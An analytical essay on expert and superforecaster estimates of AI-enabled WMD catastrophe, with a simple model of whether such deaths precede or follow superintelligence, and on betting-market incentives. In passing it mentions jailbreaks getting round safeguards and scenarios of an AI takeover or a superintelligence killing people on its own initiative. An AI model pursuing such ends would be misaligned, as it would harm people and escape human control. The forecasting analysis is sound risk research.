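The estimate also seems optimistic about jailbreaks, unless the experts were relying mostly on DNA screening, because many people can use a single working jailbreak or leaked model. Still, safeguards can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. In Righetti's model, the danger comes mainly from large numbers of people with little training, who are the most likely to give up after an AI refuses a request or a DNA order is rejected.

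### Slow and rapid progress to 2030

The forecasts so far concern epidemics, but the Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel on AI in general, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts come from universities, industry and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

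Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe related to AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists answered once on the assumption that AI progress to 2030 is slow and once on the assumption that it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

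| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress multiplies the forecasters' risk estimates by about 12 for the period up to 2030 and by five for the longer periods. The same people gave higher figures for the same question when they assumed more capable AI, so they evidently think that risk rises with capability. The figures don't show whether it rises steadily between the two levels of capability or jumps at some point between them.

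The figures also don't show whether the strict precondition view is correct. The slow scenario describes AI only up to 2030, so a panelist who believed that nothing less than superintelligence could kill a tenth of humanity might still give 2% by 2100, because they thought superintelligence would probably exist by then. In the rapid scenario, AI that surpasses the best humans at everything might already be superintelligence or close to it, so a panelist with the same belief could give 10%.

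The question also covers every kind of AI catastrophe, including an engineered pandemic, an AI takeover with robots, or a famine after AI wrecked the systems that distribute food. Panelists did not have to say which they had in mind.

The median expert's estimate of 0.08% by 2030 comes closest to testing the strict view, because in the slow scenario AI is still an assistant throughout that period. Someone who holds that view should put the WMD part of the risk at zero. But the estimate covers all causes together, and it is so close to zero that either side could cite it as support. The strict view is also most plausible for killing a tenth of humanity, and the panel might have given quite different answers about an attack that killed a thousand people.

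Combining the two scenarios into a single forecast would require the probability of each. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that an earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, which is easily mistaken for the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance and that everybody will recognise it if it comes. He should expect the percentage to be either 100 or zero, so his median forecast would be zero, not 30. Multiplying LEAP's percentages by the risks in the table would therefore give a meaningless number. According to the post, the LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the issue did not affect its main findings.

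### Forecasts that count money as well as deaths

The same LEAP survey included a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031 and an even chance it will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25).

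Most of the 62% has little to do with weapons, though people who think AI is already dangerous could easily quote it in support. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-enabled military systems. Deliberate human weaponisation of AI ranked lower, in a group with transport accidents. Such weaponisation need not involve a weapon of mass destruction, since using AI to aim an armed drone at a crowd would presumably count.

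This ranking partly reflects the question's low threshold for harm. A power grid failure could do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone, and a single airliner crash could kill more than 50 people. Neither event could kill a million people, and hardly any transport accident could, so weaponisation would probably rank higher in a question about that many deaths.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a higher threshold for deaths and produced more alarming figures. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities" within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions against AI risks.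 For weapons and cyberattacks, the estimate was 21.0%, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports the result as a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions". The study defined a catastrophe more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm, such as damage to democracy, on the scale of a whole civilisation. A computer virus that cost companies more than $100 billion would qualify even if nobody died, so the figure is not a forecast of deaths alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on financial loss because it is easier to count.

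The categories make it even harder to isolate an estimate for WMD. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malicious software and autonomous weapons as well as biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. "Dangerous capabilities" covers persuasion, deception and weapons design, whether a human misuses the AI or the AI acts on its own. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong in both categories, so the two percentages should not be added.

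The Delphi figures are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave a roughly 16% chance that AI of any kind would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance by late 2030 for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The intangible harms could explain some of the difference.

Averaging probably explains some of the rest. LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. If nine experts out of ten say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is nearly 10%. The experts may also have given every risk a substantial probability because they were asked about each one separately. Even assuming that organisations took pragmatic precautions, they put each of the 24 risks above 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance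 of at least one catastrophe within five years would be over 70% (1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71). The risks overlap, so the implied total is lower, but probably few of the experts would have given such a high figure if asked for the total directly.

In the study, weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even with pragmatic precautions, but the biology experts in the 2025 study thought safeguards could bring the risk of an epidemic almost back to its original level. Both groups could be right, because safeguards against epidemics, such as DNA screening, do not prevent cyberattacks.

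The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus forecast in late 2025 of a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030. This forecast has no financial threshold, and it includes accidents and epidemics among animals or crops, whether or not AI is involved. This broad scope probably explains why 7% over about four years is so much higher than the 0.3% a year that the biology experts gave.

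### The reasons forecasters give

Forecasters' written explanations can be more useful than their numbers because they show whether forecasters treat superintelligence as a requirement. The earliest detailed explanations come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Teams wrote down the best arguments for high and low estimates.

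Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that most teams expected technology to make pathogens easier to make or alter, so that more people could create a dangerous one. They disagreed about how hard it would be to engineer a virus that was both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would use it successfully. Many thought biological weapons had little strategic value, because attackers cannot aim them and have simpler ways to kill. None of the arguments Williams reports depends on superintelligence. Much like Amodei's essay four years later, they concern access to the technology and attackers' motives.

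The tournament's estimates are now dated, but they show how much specialists and generalists can differ. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median biorisk expert gave about 10%. For a pathogen that killed more than 10%, the median estimates were 0.8% and 3%. Only 14 people counted as biorisk experts, and seven of them completed the final survey. The organisers had also recruited partly among people who study existential risk.

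How those experts compared with the superforecasters also depended on the death toll. They expected about 3.4 biological weapons attacks killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, more than the superforecasters' two. But their median forecast for attacks killing at least 100,000 was zero, while the superforecasters expected a total of about 0.19. Williams suggests that some experts who gave high figures for catastrophe may have been thinking of routes the narrower questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose.

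Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, published another set of estimates in October 2024, for events that would kill over a million people in any one of the next ten years. The group gave 10% for AI and 2.2% for biological weapons. An event could count in more than one category, so an attack with a biological weapon that AI had invented would count in both. If the estimates are consistent, the group's chance of such an attack is at most 2.2%, and most of the 10% must come from something else. However, only three members gave a figure for biological weapons. Six gave one for AI, and their answers ranged from 1% to 40%.

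One member commented that "absurd kinds of bio attacks become possible with (narrow) AI" and gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example. This directly contradicts the strict view, since AlphaFold is a specialised tool with no general intelligence. The member thought that the international taboo against biological weapons was strong and that the main danger was terrorists acquiring them. However, this is only one person's comment, and it gives no evidence that attackers could use such a tool.

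The three claims about capability leave out the speed of progress. Optimists and pessimists among the LEAP panelists of 2026 agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. On this account, the danger depends on how quickly AI improves as well as on how capable it becomes. Mediocre models that arrived suddenly could be more dangerous than much better ones that arrived after two decades of work on vaccines and DNA screening.

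The panelists disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before one that large could occur. If one of these smaller disasters were a chemical or biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help, the deaths would refute the strict view long before any larger catastrophe.

They also disagreed about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of this century's risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others replied that the main dangers from other sources remain substantial without AI. The first group may well be right about how widely people will use AI, but an attacker's use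 of a chatbot would not show that he needed it.

The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who expected this to happen early saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI systems already had dangerous capabilities. Those who expected it later argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate the use of a product after its release.

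On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not meet the terms of the survey question, because the company had already released both models. It shows that a government was willing to restrict access to models well short of superintelligence, but not that officials were right about the danger.

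### No published answers on "only after superintelligence"

A more direct way to learn how forecasters divide the probability would be to ask them when AI-enabled WMD deaths will first occur, with "only after superintelligence exists" as one possible answer. No public market or survey appears to have published answers to such a question, so there is no reliable figure for the share who would choose that option.

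Some forecasting questions come close to this one. will_aldred (2024) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether nuclear deterrence would have broken down five years after the arrival of AGI, and forecasters gave a 30% chance. That question links a danger to a stage of AI, but it counts from the arrival of AGI and does not require any deaths. A commenter on Manifold suggested asking whether machine learning would directly cause a dramatic disaster with at least 100 deaths before AI could do all the major kinds of work in a hard science. The answer would show which came first, but the disaster could involve any kind of AI failure, and AI that could do all that work would still fall short of superintelligence.

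The Forecasting Research Institute would be well placed to ask forecasters directly whether they expect a major AI disaster before or after AGI. It asked the LEAP panel when AGI would arrive in the survey before the one on catastrophes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Comparing each panelist's answers across the two surveys would not be enough, because someone who expects AGI around 2045 and a major AI disaster by 2050 could expect either to come first.

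The nearest thing to a published split is the reasoning of a single member of Samotsvety. This forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. If it arrived, the chance that AI would cause over a million deaths in a year was 70%, and if it didn't, the chance was 20%. The overall chance is then:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

About 30% of this forecaster's total (0.12 out of 0.40) comes from futures in which superintelligence does not arrive within the decade. The other 70% comes from futures in which it does. Some of the deaths in those futures could happen before it arrives, so at most 70% of the total depends on superintelligence arriving first. The forecaster also thought AI-powered war or misuse was more likely if AI came fairly close to superintelligence without reaching it, which fits the gradual view.

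The split covers all deaths that AI causes, including those in wars fought with AI and ordinary weapons. This forecaster's overall estimate of 40% matches the highest of the group's six answers, so they were probably its most pessimistic member. They thought superintelligence was both likely and very dangerous, but still gave AI short of superintelligence a one-in-five chance of contributing to a million deaths in a single year.

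## Why "after superintelligence" can be likely even if superintelligence is not required

People who don't think superintelligence is strictly required may still choose an "only after superintelligence" option if they expect superintelligence soon. A simple model shows how much their answer depends on the arrival date.

### Which event comes first

Let *h* be the yearly rate of a first AI-enabled WMD attack that causes mass death, for as long as superintelligence does not exist. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which superintelligence arrives. If both rates are constant and neither affects the other, the chance that neither event has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−(*h*+*a*)*t*). Multiplying this by *h* and adding up over all future years gives the chance that the attack comes first:

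before = h ÷ (h + a)

If superintelligence is nine times as likely as an attack at any given moment, for example, the attack comes first one time in ten.

In all other cases superintelligence comes first. Let *q* be the chance that AI-enabled WMD deaths on this scale happen at some point after that. The post-superintelligence option and "never" then divide the remaining probability:

only after = q × a ÷ (h + a)

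never = (1 − q) × a ÷ (h + a)

People usually give a median arrival date, not a rate. If the rate *a* is constant, a median *m* years away means *a* = 0.693 ÷ *m*. A median 5 years away therefore means a rate of 13.9% a year, and a median 25 years away means 2.8% a year.

An illustrative value for *h* is 1.2% a year, the difference between the biology experts' median forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% for a large epidemic. The value used for *q*, 10%, is invented.

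| Median arrival of superintelligence | Before | Only after | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 9% | 83% |
| 25 years | 30% | 7% | 63% |

The two rows could describe two forecasters who agree about how dangerous present AI is and how dangerous superintelligence would be, but disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. That disagreement alone is enough to change whether "before" or "only after" is more likely. The two are equally likely when *h* = *qa*, which in this example means a median arrival about 5.8 years away. This threshold depends heavily on *q*. If *q* were 50%, "only after" would remain more likely until the median was about 29 years away.

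Setting *h* to zero represents the strict precondition view. Whatever the arrival date, "before" then gets 0%, "only after" gets 10% and "never" gets 90%. Someone who rejects that view but expects superintelligence in five years gives "only after" 9%, which is too close to 10% to tell the two views apart. The clearer difference is that this person gives "before" 8% instead of 0%.

An attacker also needs time to prepare. Let *h* now be the rate at which people begin attacks that would eventually succeed, and suppose each takes *L* years to prepare. An attack comes first only if superintelligence has still not arrived when preparation ends, which multiplies the "before" share by *e*^(−*aL*). With *L* = 3, the share falls from 8% to about 5% if the median arrival is 5 years away, and from 30% to about 28% if it is 25 years away. Preparation may take less than three years. The Soviet factory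 at Stepnogorsk took five, but Amodei expects weeks or months with a model's guidance. A six-month delay would reduce the 8% only to about 7%.

With a five-year median and *L* = 3, superintelligence arrives during the delay in about a third of the cases where the attack would otherwise have come first. If the attackers then finish with the older model they started with, the deaths come after superintelligence even though it contributed nothing.

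### What the model leaves out

The assumption most likely to mislead is that *h* stays the same whatever happens to *a*. Rapid progress should bring superintelligence sooner and make the models before it more dangerous. If it multiplied both rates by five, so that *h* was 6% and *a* was 13.9%, "before" would be 30% and "only after" 7%, as in the 25-year row. An early arrival date therefore favours the post-superintelligence option only if the danger from lesser AI doesn't rise as much. Forecasters do seem to think this danger rises, since the LEAP experts gave much higher risks when they assumed rapid progress.

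Constant rates also leave out improving defences. If vaccines, DNA screening and policing reduced *h* by a tenth every year, "before" in the 25-year row would fall from 30% to about 9%, roughly level with "only after". But *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by a forecaster who monitors large-scale risks, points out that good defences against biological weapons might lead an attacker to choose something else. If the attacker chose a nerve agent, the death would still be from a weapon of mass destruction, so *h* would fall by less than the biological forecasts suggest.

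Some people are more or less uncertain about the arrival date than the model assumes. A constant rate with a five-year median gives about a 13% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year and about the same chance that it takes more than 15 years. Someone sure it would arrive in exactly five years would put "before" at 6% instead of 8%. Someone who couldn't choose between the two medians in the table should average the rows, which gives 19% before and 8% after.

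The model also has no deadline, so even a very rare attack becomes almost certain if superintelligence never arrives. Real questions close on some date, and for one that opened at the start of 2027 and closed at the end of 2050, the "before" share in the 25-year row would be about 19%.

In the table, the total chance of mass death rises from 17% with the early date for superintelligence to 37% with the late one, because the model holds *h* and *q* fixed however long superintelligence takes to arrive. In practice, people could use the extra years to strengthen defences and make superintelligence safer, so the table is not a reason to build it sooner.

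### When forecasters expect superintelligence

Estimates of superintelligence's arrival date vary enough to cover both rows of the table. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's members have never been confident of that year. Their *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives median forecasts of December 2030 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and January 2035 (Eli Lifland) for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone that would come before superintelligence.

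Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018, as the project reconstructs it, to 2027 by the end of 2022. Someone who treated those dates as dates for superintelligence and kept the example's *h* and *q* would have lowered the probability of "before" from 47% to about 7% over those four years, without changing their mind about any weapon.

The group's forecasts have moved slightly earlier again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its latest update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives his calculation. He estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over unaided work, and that this gain doubles every five months. He thinks full automation corresponds to a twenty-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put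 full automation in spring 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the starting figure. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 4% to 20% faster, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 20%, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029. A survey of Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at about four-fold, which would give the autumn of 2027. An AI that can do all coding is still not superintelligent, so forecasters also have to guess how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

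The August dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down. Anyone who expects them to would use a lower value of *a*.

Other forecasts fall on both sides. Sam Altman expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and the heads of rival companies expect it sooner (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). They all sell AI and benefit if investors believe these forecasts. About 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2032. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*).

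These dates also depend on how the question is worded. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that surveyed AI researchers gave a 25% chance that AI could do all tasks better than a human by 2032, but expected the automation of all jobs to take much longer. He suspects the researchers had not thought about it very carefully.

News reports add to the confusion. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the AI Futures Project's new date for superintelligence. The project objected to several such stories, including one in the Guardian with nearly the same headline. The stories had compared the year the project once thought most likely with a later median, and had presented results based on Lifland's estimates as Kokotajlo's view. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. In the constant-rate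 model, the most likely year is always the coming one, even when the median is 25 years away.

### Different reasons for the same answer

Expecting superintelligence to arrive early is only one reason to choose the post-superintelligence option. Each row of this table gives a reason, where it fits in the model, and a question that would reveal it.

| Why someone chooses the option | In the model | A question that would reveal it |
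|---|---|---|
| Lesser AI cannot enable such deaths | *h* is zero | If AI stopped improving just short of superintelligence, how likely would AI-enabled WMD deaths be within 25 years? |
| Superintelligence will arrive before anyone succeeds | *a* is large | When will superintelligence arrive? |
| People will be more dangerous once they have superintelligence | *q* is large | If superintelligence arrives first, how likely are such deaths within ten years in attacks that people plan? |
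| Superintelligence itself will do the killing | *q* is large | If superintelligence arrives first, how likely are such deaths within ten years in attacks that no human ordered? |

The question about AI that stops improving is the clearest test of the strict view, because someone who holds that view should answer zero, while someone who accepts the 1.2% rate should answer 26% (1 − *e*^(−0.012×25)). The same two people gave the post-superintelligence option 10% and 9%, respectively.

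A large *q* can come from human attackers, superintelligence or both. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay, tried to separate these sources, though it estimated the risk after AGI, not after superintelligence. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, it estimated a 5.7% chance that humanity loses control of AI and suffers a disaster from which it never recovers. It put the chance of an equally severe disaster by other routes at 6.0%, such as a pandemic or nuclear war that AI makes more likely while still under human control. When the essay included disasters from which humanity could recover, the other routes accounted for about 65% of the total.

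The split between the routes is the essay's judgement, and the total of 26% comes from prediction-site figures that have since changed. One was a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) later put that at 30%, with a range from 10% to about 67%. Using 30% would reduce the essay's total to about 18%. Still, the essay shows that a person can expect much more danger after a breakthrough in AI without expecting the AI to turn against people.

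A superintelligence acting on its own could kill people without using a weapon of mass destruction. In one possible ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In a Manifold market on how AI would kill everyone if it did, traders thought a gradual seizure of resources the most likely method and an engineered pandemic the next, according to *AI Doom Markets*. Someone who fears extinction by starvation should put those deaths under "never" in a question about WMD, but might well choose the post-superintelligence option because it sounds closest to their view.

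Conditional questions let people compare sources of risk without first agreeing on how large the total risk is, as *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* observes. But if the condition never comes true, nobody can check the answers. The question also has to explain why the condition holds, since a forecaster who imagines that a treaty stopped AI from improving will expect fewer attacks than one who imagines that a war did so by destroying the chip factories.

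### Deciding when superintelligence has arrived

Asking whether an event will happen before or after superintelligence requires a precise definition of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". That is clear enough for discussion, but judges could disagree for years over "much better" and "virtually all", because models improve unevenly. If an AI-assisted chemical attack killed 200 people in 2031, when the best models outperformed experts at most tasks but still failed at a few ordinary ones, judges could use this definition to argue either that superintelligence already existed or that it did not.

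Relying on official statements would be worse, because Trump and his officials already use "superintelligence" for AI of any kind. A question set to resolve when a government announced that superintelligence had arrived could have resolved in 2026.

A panel of judges can settle such disputes. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to decide questions that can't be settled any other way, and it marks some questions as perhaps impossible to resolve at all. A council makes a bet possible, but forecasters then have to predict its members' opinions as well as events. It would be better to publish a list of tasks in advance and say superintelligence has arrived when a model beats the best humans at a stated share of them. The list would be somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could change it after an attack.

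The question also needs a rule for how much AI must contribute to the deaths. *The curve of AI death* would count an artificial plague more readily the more AI's contribution explained how contagious and deadly it was. This rule works for a newly designed virus but fails for a known one. If an attacker could grow a known virus only with AI's help, AI would have made the attack possible without making the virus any more contagious or deadly.

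Rob Bensinger, commenting on a Manifold market about deaths from AI agents, suggested counting disasters up to two years after AI could do all the main kinds of work in a hard science. A fixed period like this would let a question about *q* close on a known schedule, but it would miss slower dangers. Bensinger also thought a disaster two years after that point would come far too late to serve as a warning.

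### Bets that few people would live to collect

Money can make forecasters more careful, but only if they expect to collect it. Bensinger pointed out that very few people think Manifold would still exist after AI killed a billion people. A reader of *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* reports seeing people bet against extinction with the reasoning "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

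This pushes the price of "only after" too low. The forecaster who expects superintelligence in five years gives 8% to "before", 9% to "only after" and 83% to "never". Suppose that in half of the "only after" cases nobody is left to pay out. If he cares only about winnings when he bets, he will ignore those cases, and his fair prices become about 8%, 5% and 87%. "Before" is now priced higher than "only after", although his beliefs haven't changed. The effect would be larger if disasters caused by superintelligence tend to kill either everyone or hardly anyone.

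Impatience pushes prices the same way. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) examines questions that resolve as soon as an event happens or, failing that, at a deadline. Only a "yes" can resolve early, so a forecaster who prefers early rewards does best by overstating the chance of "yes". Suppose he believes an event has a 30% chance of happening by the deadline, including a 20% chance of happening early, and he values an early reward 50% more than a late one. Under a standard scoring rule, the paper's formula gives his best report as (0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.20 × 0.5), or about 36%.

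Hoga and Lehmann then compared the forecasts of 202 people on Metaculus with what happened. Among events given a 25% chance, 23.2% of those with a fixed date occurred, compared with 17.1% of those that could happen at any time. The gap remained after they adjusted for the topics of the questions and compared forecasts made by the same person. They attribute it to impatience, though forecasters may also expect change too soon.

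Some forecasters admit to doing this. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes one of the best forecasters on another site, who noted that a question could earn him many points soon but probably couldn't go against him for five years. By then, he wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

Tournament organisers have tried to reward forecasts about the distant future without waiting for the outcomes. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. On some questions, it also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' forecasts. This helps show whether people understand one another, but it rewards knowing the common opinion, which can be wrong.

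Asking the simpler question of which comes first, an AI-enabled WMD attack that causes mass death or superintelligence, avoids much of the trouble. A bet on this question can pay out as soon as either happens, usually while the bettors are still alive. If the rates of both events are constant, the average wait is the same whichever comes first, so bettors' impatience favours neither answer. If the rates change, impatience could favour either. Hoga and Lehmann warn that the direction of this effect is hard to predict when an event can both happen early and be ruled out early.

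A commenter on *AI 2027* offered to stake up to $10,000 against an early arrival, but conceded that the offer makes no sense to people certain of doom or utopia soon after AGI, because money would then be worthless. Such a person would want the money now and repay it only if the world carried on as normal. That makes the bet a kind of loan, and the commenter accepted that a bank might offer better terms.
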